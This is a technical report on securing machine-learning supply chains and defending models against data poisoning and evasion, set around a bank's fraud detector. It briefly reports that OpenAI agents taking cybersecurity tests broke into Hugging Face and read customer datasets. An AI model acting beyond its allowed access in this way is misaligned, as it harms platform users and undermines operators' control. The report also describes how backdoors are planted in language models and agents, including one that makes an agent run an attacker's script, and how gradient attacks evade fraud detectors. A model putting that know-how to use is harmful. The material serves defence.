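Many people choose a model by its name, which attackers exploit. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository posed as an OpenAI project called "Privacy Filter" and spread malware that steals credentials. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports 244,000 affected users. That figure is unconfirmed, and if it comes from a download counter, it includes people who never ran the malicious script. The malware was in loader.py, so safetensors weights would not have protected anyone who ran that file.

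An account with a false name can also attract uploads. In a case described in *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher registered an organisation account under a company's name. Employees found it, assumed it was official, joined and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change all of these models.

If an author deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, programs that still request the old model by name may receive the new owner's files. Expired domains create the same weakness in image datasets.

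Attackers have also altered genuine packages. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build process of Ultralytics, the library behind many YOLO models, so the project's own release system published versions with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. These versions had genuine provenance records because the project's real build system had produced them.

A stolen publishing credential makes such an attack easier, and many are publicly exposed. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that a scan of all public datasets on Hugging Face found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. Ayrey did the scan for Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Some of the credentials would have let a thief add code to widely installed software, though the scan doesn't show that anyone did.

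The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed the hub's own credentials and internal datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline that the company later published. According to the timeline, the only customer content that OpenAI's agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests the agents were taking. The agents also read operational metadata about search queries on the dataset server. The company said no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages were affected.

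Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. A cautious team could also compare the hashes of files it downloaded after the attack began on 9 July with those of older copies. After an earlier break-in in 2024, the company suspected that intruders had accessed secrets stored with some hosted applications. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company revoked tokens and encouraged users to switch to fine-grained ones, which can limit a thief to particular repositories.

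### Signatures and bills of materials

Keeping a private signing key secret for years is difficult, so many software projects use Sigstore, which doesn't need a long-lived key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how it works. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub or Google, receives a one-time certificate and signs the file with it. Sigstore records the event in a public append-only log. Someone who downloads the file checks the signature, the log entry and the account that signed. Checking the account is essential because an attacker can use Sigstore to make a valid signature from their own account.

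The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and other supporting files that people edit later. The paper's attack uses these unsigned files. It fails if the publisher signs the whole folder and the operator checks the signature whenever the model is used.

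The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from a foundation for open-source security, defines a signature that covers a hash of every file in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its NGC catalogue, but that operators still have to set up the check on downloads themselves. Red Hat sells software that includes an automatic check before a model starts. These examples are weak evidence of how many models on public hubs have signatures, or how many operators check them.

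A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For an AI model, it can also include the training datasets, licence, base model and known limitations. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the list shows what a file contains, but not which hub delivered it. Sigstore doesn't show that either, because two hubs can host the same signed file.

The two main standards for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX to include datasets and training artefacts and checked the result against regulations, industry use cases and interviews with practitioners.

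Many publishers don't supply enough information to fill in a bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. This overstates how much publishers supplied, because every model got 20 points for basic fields, such as a serial number, that the tool can fill in without their help. About 73% of the bills included a licence and 39% named a dataset. The section on limitations, evaluation and similar documentation was only 19.5% complete on average.

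The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It left two fields empty for all 97,940 models, which seems unlikely if poor documentation from publishers were the only cause. The study also doesn't measure adoption, because Erfan and colleagues generated the lists themselves. A bank that wants a bill of materials for a downloaded model will therefore probably have to write much of it.

### Accepting a component

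The bank can now set out what has to happen before a downloaded component reaches its training cluster or query interface.

The bank starts by pinning an exact version, because a request for the "latest" model may return different files tomorrow. A commit identifier refers to one state of the repository, but many of these identifiers still rely on SHA-1, so the bank should also record a SHA-256 hash of every file. It should keep its own copy in case the author deletes the original. Pinning protects against a hijacked name, because the new owner can't produce different files with the same hashes. But pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so somebody must watch for security notices and decide when to update.

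The bank then verifies the signature and checks the signer's account and the list of files covered. Often there will be no signature, in which case the bank can ask the publisher for the hashes through a separate channel. If the bank signs its own copy, that protects the copy from later changes but doesn't show where the files came from.

Staff load a component for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords, no outside connection and nothing of value on its disks. They check whether it tried to open a connection or read files it didn't need, then wipe the machine. Finding no suspicious activity doesn't prove that the component is safe, since malware can activate later or behave differently when it detects a test machine.

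Whenever possible, the bank should choose a format that can't run code. If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can load it on the isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and take only that file out. To check the conversion, they should run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The code that uses the weights must come from a library that the bank has checked separately, and the pickle file should not remain where software might load it by default. For datasets, staff should likewise run the loading script in isolation and export the records to a plain table.

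Next, the bank enters the component in its bill of materials, along with the component's source, hashes, licence, known training data and the systems that use it. If a publisher announces in August that its releases since May contained malware, the bank can find every affected system in minutes.

Before approving the shop model, the bank tests it on a fixed set of genuine and fake shops and examines the cases where it disagrees with the previous version. This catches ordinary faults and perhaps a crude backdoor. A well-hidden backdoor would probably pass, so the bank should also check new merchants in a way that doesn't depend on the downloaded model, such as looking them up in the company register.

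Finally, the bank keeps the previous version of the model, with its library versions, settings and score thresholds, so that it can switch back. Switching back does not help if the previous version has the same problem, for example because the publisher's training data was poisoned from the start. The bank then needs a model from another source or a manual process.

An auditor should ask for evidence that each of these steps took place.

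| Step | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Pin an exact version | Commit identifier and SHA-256 hashes, and a deployment log with the same hashes |
| Verify the signature | Output of the check with the signer's account and the files covered, and proof that the check rejects a deliberately altered file |
| Load in isolation | The machine's network and access settings, and its log from the first load |
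| Prefer formats that can't run code | List of all model files by format, with a named approver and an end date for each exception |
| Record the component | The bill of materials, and a live demonstration of finding every system that uses a chosen component |
| Test behaviour | Results for the old and new versions on the same test set, and the name of the person who accepted the differences |
| Keep a route back | Date, duration and outcome of the last rehearsal |

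These records may describe a different file from the one in use. The auditor should therefore pick a running model, have its files hashed on the spot and look for those hashes in the bill of materials.

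## Finding poisoned records and training in spite of them

Provenance records and signatures don't reveal poison that was already in a page when the crawler saved it. The bank has to find that poison in the data or in the finished model, or train in a way that limits the damage.

### What poisoned records do during training

A training program processes records in small groups called batches. For each batch, it calculates and makes a small change to the parameters that would make the model's outputs fit the labels better. A poisoned record affects the parameters no more strongly than any other record, so it succeeds when few other records shift them in the opposite direction.

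Label flipping is the simplest kind of poisoning, as when an intruder changes "fraud" to "honest" in the bank's label table. Correctly labelled payments of the same kind counteract the false labels, so the intruder has to change a large share of them. The poisoned share also matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and stage of training. A simple smooth theory gives *a* = 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the paper develops a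 theory that allows values below 2, at which damage shrinks more slowly as the poisoned share falls.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, so checking the labels by eye won't reveal the attack. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular cat as a dog. The attacker slightly changes the pixels in pictures of dogs so that the model represents them internally much as it represents that cat. As the model learns to label these pictures "dog", it also becomes more likely to classify that cat as a dog.

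A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean records don't contain, so no clean record pairs the trigger with a different label. If every page with the words "Norvane Certified Merchant" has the label "genuine", the phrase predicts the label perfectly, and the model can learn this without getting worse at anything else.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces backdoors in neural networks to a Trojan that Geigel described in 2013. The best-known early example is BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. Their model read traffic signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Attacks on text followed, first using particular words as triggers and later a writing style or a sentence structure, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). A defender can't find style and structure triggers by searching for a suspicious phrase.

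### The 250-document experiment

Adding more clean records may not weaken a backdoor much if they don't contradict its trigger. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

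Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and considered the attack a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the results by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Poisoning 0.0035% of the largest model's training text would have taken about 5,400 documents.

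Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, resuming its training from saved intermediate versions. The trigger, three invented Latin-sounding words, made the model switch from English to German. The attack succeeded about equally often at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In one version of the test, it worked well after four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,000 examples rather than 250. Fewer might have been enough if they had been scattered, because packing poison so densely makes each example less effective. Still, there is no reason to treat 250 as a constant for every kind of backdoor.

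The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave the same result.

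Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. After one attack with five poisoned batches, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop took much longer than the last. How quickly a backdoor faded also depended on how the poison was spread among the batches, but three test cases were too few to explain the relationship.

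### Backdoors that survive later training

Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that so few documents could teach a model to steal data, or that the attack would work on the much larger models now in use. Souly and colleagues also report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

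Stronger attacks can survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in an ordinary request at the targeted company.

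The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned.

| Parameters | File path trigger | Rare punctuation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poison in these tests was ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. Example conversations that showed the command in use were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% for the file path trigger in the largest model. The documents are also harder to filter out than the conversations. Their effect grew with model size, whereas the product claims that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models.

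But 0.1% of this training text is about 500,000 documents. The team also tried 2,500, with the rare punctuation trigger and a single model of 4 billion parameters. These contained slightly more text than the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment, but the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Even that low rate could matter to a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day. The gibberish attack was far more reliable, though, so a small number of documents doesn't yet look sufficient for every backdoor.

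### How clean data can strengthen poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 carried the patch, the classifier called 9.8% of them "7". The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

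They explain this with a simple regression model. As a made-up example, suppose a picture's general look as a digit from 0 to 4 is a feature of strength 3 and the patch is a feature of strength 1. Let the model's tendency to answer "7" be 3*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the weights it gives to the two features. To fit the poisoned pictures alone, the model needs 3*a* + *b* = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and training tends to find small ones. The pair with the smallest *a*² + *b*² is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, so the patch contributes only a tenth of the effect. The clean pictures add the requirement that 3*a* = 0, so *b* must be 1 and the whole effect comes from the patch.

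A team that tests a purchased dataset by training on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own data. The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. It also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data already included one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Their finding that clean data did little harm to the attack may partly depend on that pairing.

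### Filtering records before training

The simplest filters look for outliers, such as pages full of random characters. They would probably catch the gibberish documents, but not a forum answer with one false sentence.

Spectral filtering looks for a group of records that differ from the rest in the same way. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the internal numbers it produces for each record with a given label, and finds the direction in which these numbers vary most. The records farthest out along that direction are removed. If a share *p* of the records sits at a distance *d* from the others, the group adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. With *d* = 10 and an ordinary variance of 1, poison that makes up 5% of the records adds 4.75 and stands out. At the same distance, 250 poisoned documents among 100 million add 0.00025, and the direction of greatest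 variance will reflect something harmless, such as the language of the page.

An attacker can also design poisoned records so that the values the model computes internally for them overlap with those for clean records. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tan and Shokri did this in 2020 and Qi and colleagues did it in 2023.

Influence-based filtering estimates how much a particular output would have changed if a given record had been missing from the training data. A rough method compares the parameter changes the record produced in training with the changes that would make the output more likely. If they point the same way, the record probably helped to cause the output. The bank can use this only after it has seen a fake shop get through, because it needs a bad output to trace. The method can also underestimate the influence of each of 250 poisoned documents, because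 removing one changes little while the other 249 remain.

TraceGuard, a filter for captioned pictures, is based on the idea that poisoned examples must have a strong joint influence to change a model. It looks for traces of this influence across the dataset without first training the model, using existing software that turns pictures and texts into numbers. For instance, captions may be very similar while their pictures are not, or one phrase may keep recurring in captions that don't fit their pictures. TraceGuard ranks all examples by several such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings.

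In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the next best filter by share of poison caught, removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. But removing most of the poisoned examples didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of them in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%.

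The developers also tested an attacker who knew how TraceGuard works. In one attack, using two alternative wordings of the planted text cut the share of poison TraceGuard caught from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from about 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, changing both pictures and texts hid nearly all the poison, but cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. So hiding the poison can greatly weaken an attack, as the theory predicts, but doesn't always. Two other weaknesses matter more for a web-scale dataset. When the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. It also removed 5% to 20% of datasets that contained no poison.

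### Why rare poison causes so many false alarms

A filter might catch 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean ones. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

The table compares this filter with two others. In the second row, the bank uses two such filters, whose mistakes are independent, and removes only the records that both flag. The third row applies TraceGuard's average rates to the same collection, which is generous because TraceGuard performed worse on rare poison.

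| Filter | Poisoned documents found | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, 99% and 0.1% | 248 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| Two such filters that must agree | 245 | 100 | 71% |
| TraceGuard's average rates | 246 | 5.4 million | 0.005% |

Whether 100,000 false alarms matter depends on what the bank does with them. Deleting the flagged documents unread removes only 0.1% of the data, which is a small loss unless the filter tends to flag something scarce, such as pages in a minority language. Reading them at one a minute would take about 1,700 hours. If the bank wants to know whether anyone has attacked it, the filter is nearly useless by itself, since it would raise the same 100,000 alarms in a clean collection. Real filters often make the same mistakes because they check for similar things, so the much better result in the second row may not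 hold in practice.

An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches 99% of them, 250 out of 25,000 still get through. The attack is still possible, but it takes a hundred times as many documents.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the classic method for image classifiers. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer whatever else is in the image. An ordinary model needs a large patch to classify every sign as a speed limit sign, but a model with a backdoor needs only something like the sticker. An unusually small patch for one answer therefore suggests a backdoor. WaNet, an attack from 2021, evades this method by using a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger, so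 there is no small patch to find.

Language models are harder to search for triggers. A program can find a trigger in a picture by changing the pixels in tiny steps, but words can't be changed gradually. A text generator also has no short list of possible answers to try. One approach, used by a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack, is to let the model write freely and hope that it repeats text from its poisoned training documents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on one backdoor connected with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it.

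The defender may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also set off the backdoors in two models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues poisoned rarely responded to similar-looking triggers, especially after some further training on clean data.

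Monitoring a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs may not reveal a backdoor either. In backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, attention (the mechanism that sets how much each word affects the others) concentrated on the trigger. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention looked normal when the trigger was absent.

Scanning a model's weights for a backdoor doesn't require the input that triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that never runs the model. In tests on two small language models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the method, left some weights out of the fine-tuning and filled them with, for instance, random noise. Against this attacker, the top candidate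 was part of the trigger in 0 of 16 cases. With noise, the backdoor still worked every time. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence if the attacker could have known which scanner the bank uses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

The bank could also try to repair a model it can't prove is faulty. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data the bank trusts, which may remove the backdoor. Pruning removes neurons (the small units of a network) that stay inactive on clean inputs, since these may respond to the trigger. An attacker can counter pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that normal inputs also use.

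Some backdoors use many of the same parts of a model as normal behaviour, even without such a trick. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of up to 24 billion parameters with triggers that switch the output language. They compared the ten attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, the overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads. Removing the shared heads would probably damage ordinary language skills. Finding parts that react to a trigger also isn't enough to disable it. In a similar experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found many internal features that reliably detected the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the stream of numbers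 that passes from layer to layer, could suppress the change.

Results for repairs vary widely. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that, in tests on image classifiers, fine-tuning removed a BadNets backdoor in 11 of 11 runs with one set of software and settings, but in 1 of 8 with another. A bank shouldn't assume that a repair that worked in a published test will work on its own model.

Xu and colleagues also measured how repairs affect models that don't need them. For each poisoned classifier, they trained a nearly identical twin that had at most ten poisoned images in its training data and no working backdoor, then applied the same repairs to it. Fine-tuning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and a method called I-BAU lowered it by 5.70. Another method, ABL, looks for poisoned examples early in training, because models tend to learn them fast, and then makes the model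 unlearn them. It ruined 41 of 50 twins, perhaps because the examples a model learns fastest in clean data are the easy ones.

The amount of trusted data matters too. When the researchers combined pruning with fine-tuning, a twin lost 3.79 points with only 1% of the training data, but 0.28 points with all of it. If the bank has plenty of trusted data, it could therefore fine-tune every downloaded model as a precaution.

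### Voting among separately trained models

All the defences described so far can fail against an attacker who knows them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defender uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of several partitions, then trains a separate model on each partition. The models vote on every new input. Because each record lands in exactly one partition, an inserted record can affect only one model, however the attacker designs it.

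Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 11 for the two leading answers, and the other five votes go elsewhere. The attacker's best move is to switch votes from the leader to the runner-up, since each switch reduces the lead by two. After 11 switches the vote is 23 to 22, and the original answer still wins. A twelfth switch would reverse it. In general, if the leader has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is safe against

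(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) ÷ 2

inserted records, rounded down, even if ties go to the runner-up. Here that is (34 − 11 − 1) ÷ 2 = 11. Altering a record counts twice, because the old version leaves one partition and the new one may enter another. The same vote therefore guarantees safety against only five altered records.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained without poisoned data, as a sticker covering most of a sign might. The guarantee does not ensure that the original answer was right, and its strength varies between inputs because some votes are closer than others.

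With 50 models, each learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Training them all may take little more computation than training one model on everything, since the total number of records is the same, but every prediction requires running 50 models instead of one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models to get stronger guarantees, which adds to the training work.

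How much poison the method can withstand depends on how much data a model needs to learn the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine. Digits are simple enough for a model to learn from a very small partition. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no other defence can do better by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible.

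To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 100 million documents were split among them, each model would train on about 200,000. A language model trained on so little text would be far weaker than one trained on the whole collection, and running 501 of them for every answer would take a great deal of computation.

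For the fraud detector, the bank should assign all of an account's payments to the same partition, so that the guarantee applies to a number of poisoned accounts instead of payments. The example vote of 34 to 11 then holds against 11 poisoned accounts, but the gang has 300. Protecting against all 300 takes at least 601 models, and they must all agree. If the training table contains 2,000 late-night gift-card purchases, each model would train on about three of them, too few to learn which ones are fraudulent. The bank could still train a few dozen models and have an analyst review the payments on which they disagree.

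## Handling deceptive inputs and poisoned document stores at prediction time

An evasion attack changes only the input, so it can fool even a model trained on clean data. If a system looks up documents before it answers, an attacker can also plant a false one among them.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear detector scores a payment by multiplying each of its 1,000 features by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each of the others by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5, enough to take a payment's score from 0.9 to 0.4.

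Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Across 1,000 features, they typically move the score by √1,000 × 0.0005, or about 0.016, so a detector that handles random errors well may still fail against deliberate changes. With 30 features, the attacker could move the score by only 0.015, compared with 0.5 for 1,000 features. Images are easy targets because they have many thousands of pixel values.

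A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but an attacker with white-box knowledge can compute its gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each feature would change the model's error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method turns an input *x* into

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient),

where *ε* is the largest change allowed to any feature and the sign is +1 or −1. Applied to the linear detector, this gives exactly the attack above. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead. It recalculates the gradient after each step and pulls back any feature that has moved further than *ε*, which usually works better because a network's gradient changes along the way.

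Attackers who don't know a model's parameters can craft the input on a substitute model or query the real one. If the real model returns exact scores, they can change one feature slightly at a time and estimate the gradient from the results. If it only approves or blocks payments, they can start from one that passes and move it step by step towards the one they want, keeping only the steps that still pass. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that credit card fraud detectors are vulnerable to black-box attacks and to attacks developed on another model.

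Real attackers may not need any of this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

### Changes that a fraudster can make

An attacker has less freedom to alter a payment than a picture, in which any pixel can be changed. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists amounts, payment frequency, type of merchant, device details and self-reported income among the features that attackers can often change. It lists date of birth and account age among those they can't. A fraudster can still get round some of these limits, for example by buying a stolen ten-year-old account.

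Many studies of attacks on tabular data ignore limits on how a real record can be altered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 accounted for features that an attacker can't change, but only 13 also respected both the format of each field and the relationships between fields. The other studies may count attacks as successful even when the altered records could not exist in real data.

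A common way to deal with invalid records is to run an unrestricted attack and discard them afterwards. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be very misleading. The researchers attacked a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from the lender Lending Club. After filtering, an average of only 3.7 altered records were both valid and able to change the model's prediction. The researchers then repaired each record during the attack, for instance by recalculating the monthly instalment to match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. This produced 2,071 such records. When they also froze the fields that borrowers can't control, the number rose to 2,832, because the attack no longer altered fields in ways that broke other rules.

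On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, filtering left no successful attacks, while repairing records produced about 94. Freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut the number of successful attacks to about four. The payment model evidently relied more on those fields than the loan model did. The bank can therefore make evasion harder by favoring features from its own records over those the customer or merchant supplies.

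These counts don't measure what a real gang could achieve. The attack could change each numerical feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The same limit of 0.1 applied to categories, which the model represents as zeros and ones, so the attack could never switch a payment from one type of card to another, as a fraudster can. On the other hand, a gang that lowers a payment from €200 to €150 to avoid detection loses €50, which the benchmark doesn't count.

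Decision trees can be attacked even though they have no useful gradient. An attack that used only queries made XGBoost, a tree-based model common in fraud detection, rank the IEEE-CIS payments very poorly. But only 3.2% of the altered records in that test were valid, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on real payments.

### Training on deceptive inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the altered inputs. The aim is to find parameters *θ* that minimise

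average over the training data of max loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*),

where *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change within the permitted limit, and the loss a measure of the model's error. The maximum means that the developer looks for the most harmful change to each input. In practice, projected gradient descent finds an approximation. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

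Zeng and colleagues tested this on fraud and loan data, using the attack that keeps records valid and leaves fields outside the attacker's control unchanged. They measured PR-AUC, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a model gets better at ranking the rare bad cases above the good ones. The table also covers clipping, an alternative that takes little compute and moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments.

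| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

The attack made the undefended loan model worse than a random ranking, which would score about 0.20 because about 20% of the loans went bad. Adversarial training restored the model's original performance. Clipping either didn't help or made things worse, as expected when the attack's changes are far too small to push most values past the limit. But the adversarially trained models were trained on changes of the same size as those in the test, and might do worse against larger ones.

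Making a model robust to attack lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, most clearly for pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the most robust model got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary model got 99.5%. The robust model's score fell to 75.28% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the most robust model scored 78.80% on unaltered pictures, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model, and 62.12% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 4.

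Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary models have different designs. Bunzel could compare some robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, and for these the average loss was 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Even a much smaller loss could be too much for a bank. If a robust detector wrongly blocked an extra 1% of a million honest payments a day, 10,000 more customers could have a payment refused each day.

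Many other defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which researchers got past ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs and another in which researchers defeated 13 defences. A bank thinking of buying such a defence should ask who has tried to break it and whether they knew how it worked.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input then has little effect, because the noisy copies of the original and the altered input largely overlap.

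Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem behind the guarantee, which dates from 2019. No change shorter than *R* can alter the answer, where

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

- *R* is the certified radius. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features.
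- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution.
- *p*A is the probability that the model gives the leading answer for a noisy copy.
- *p*B is the same probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.

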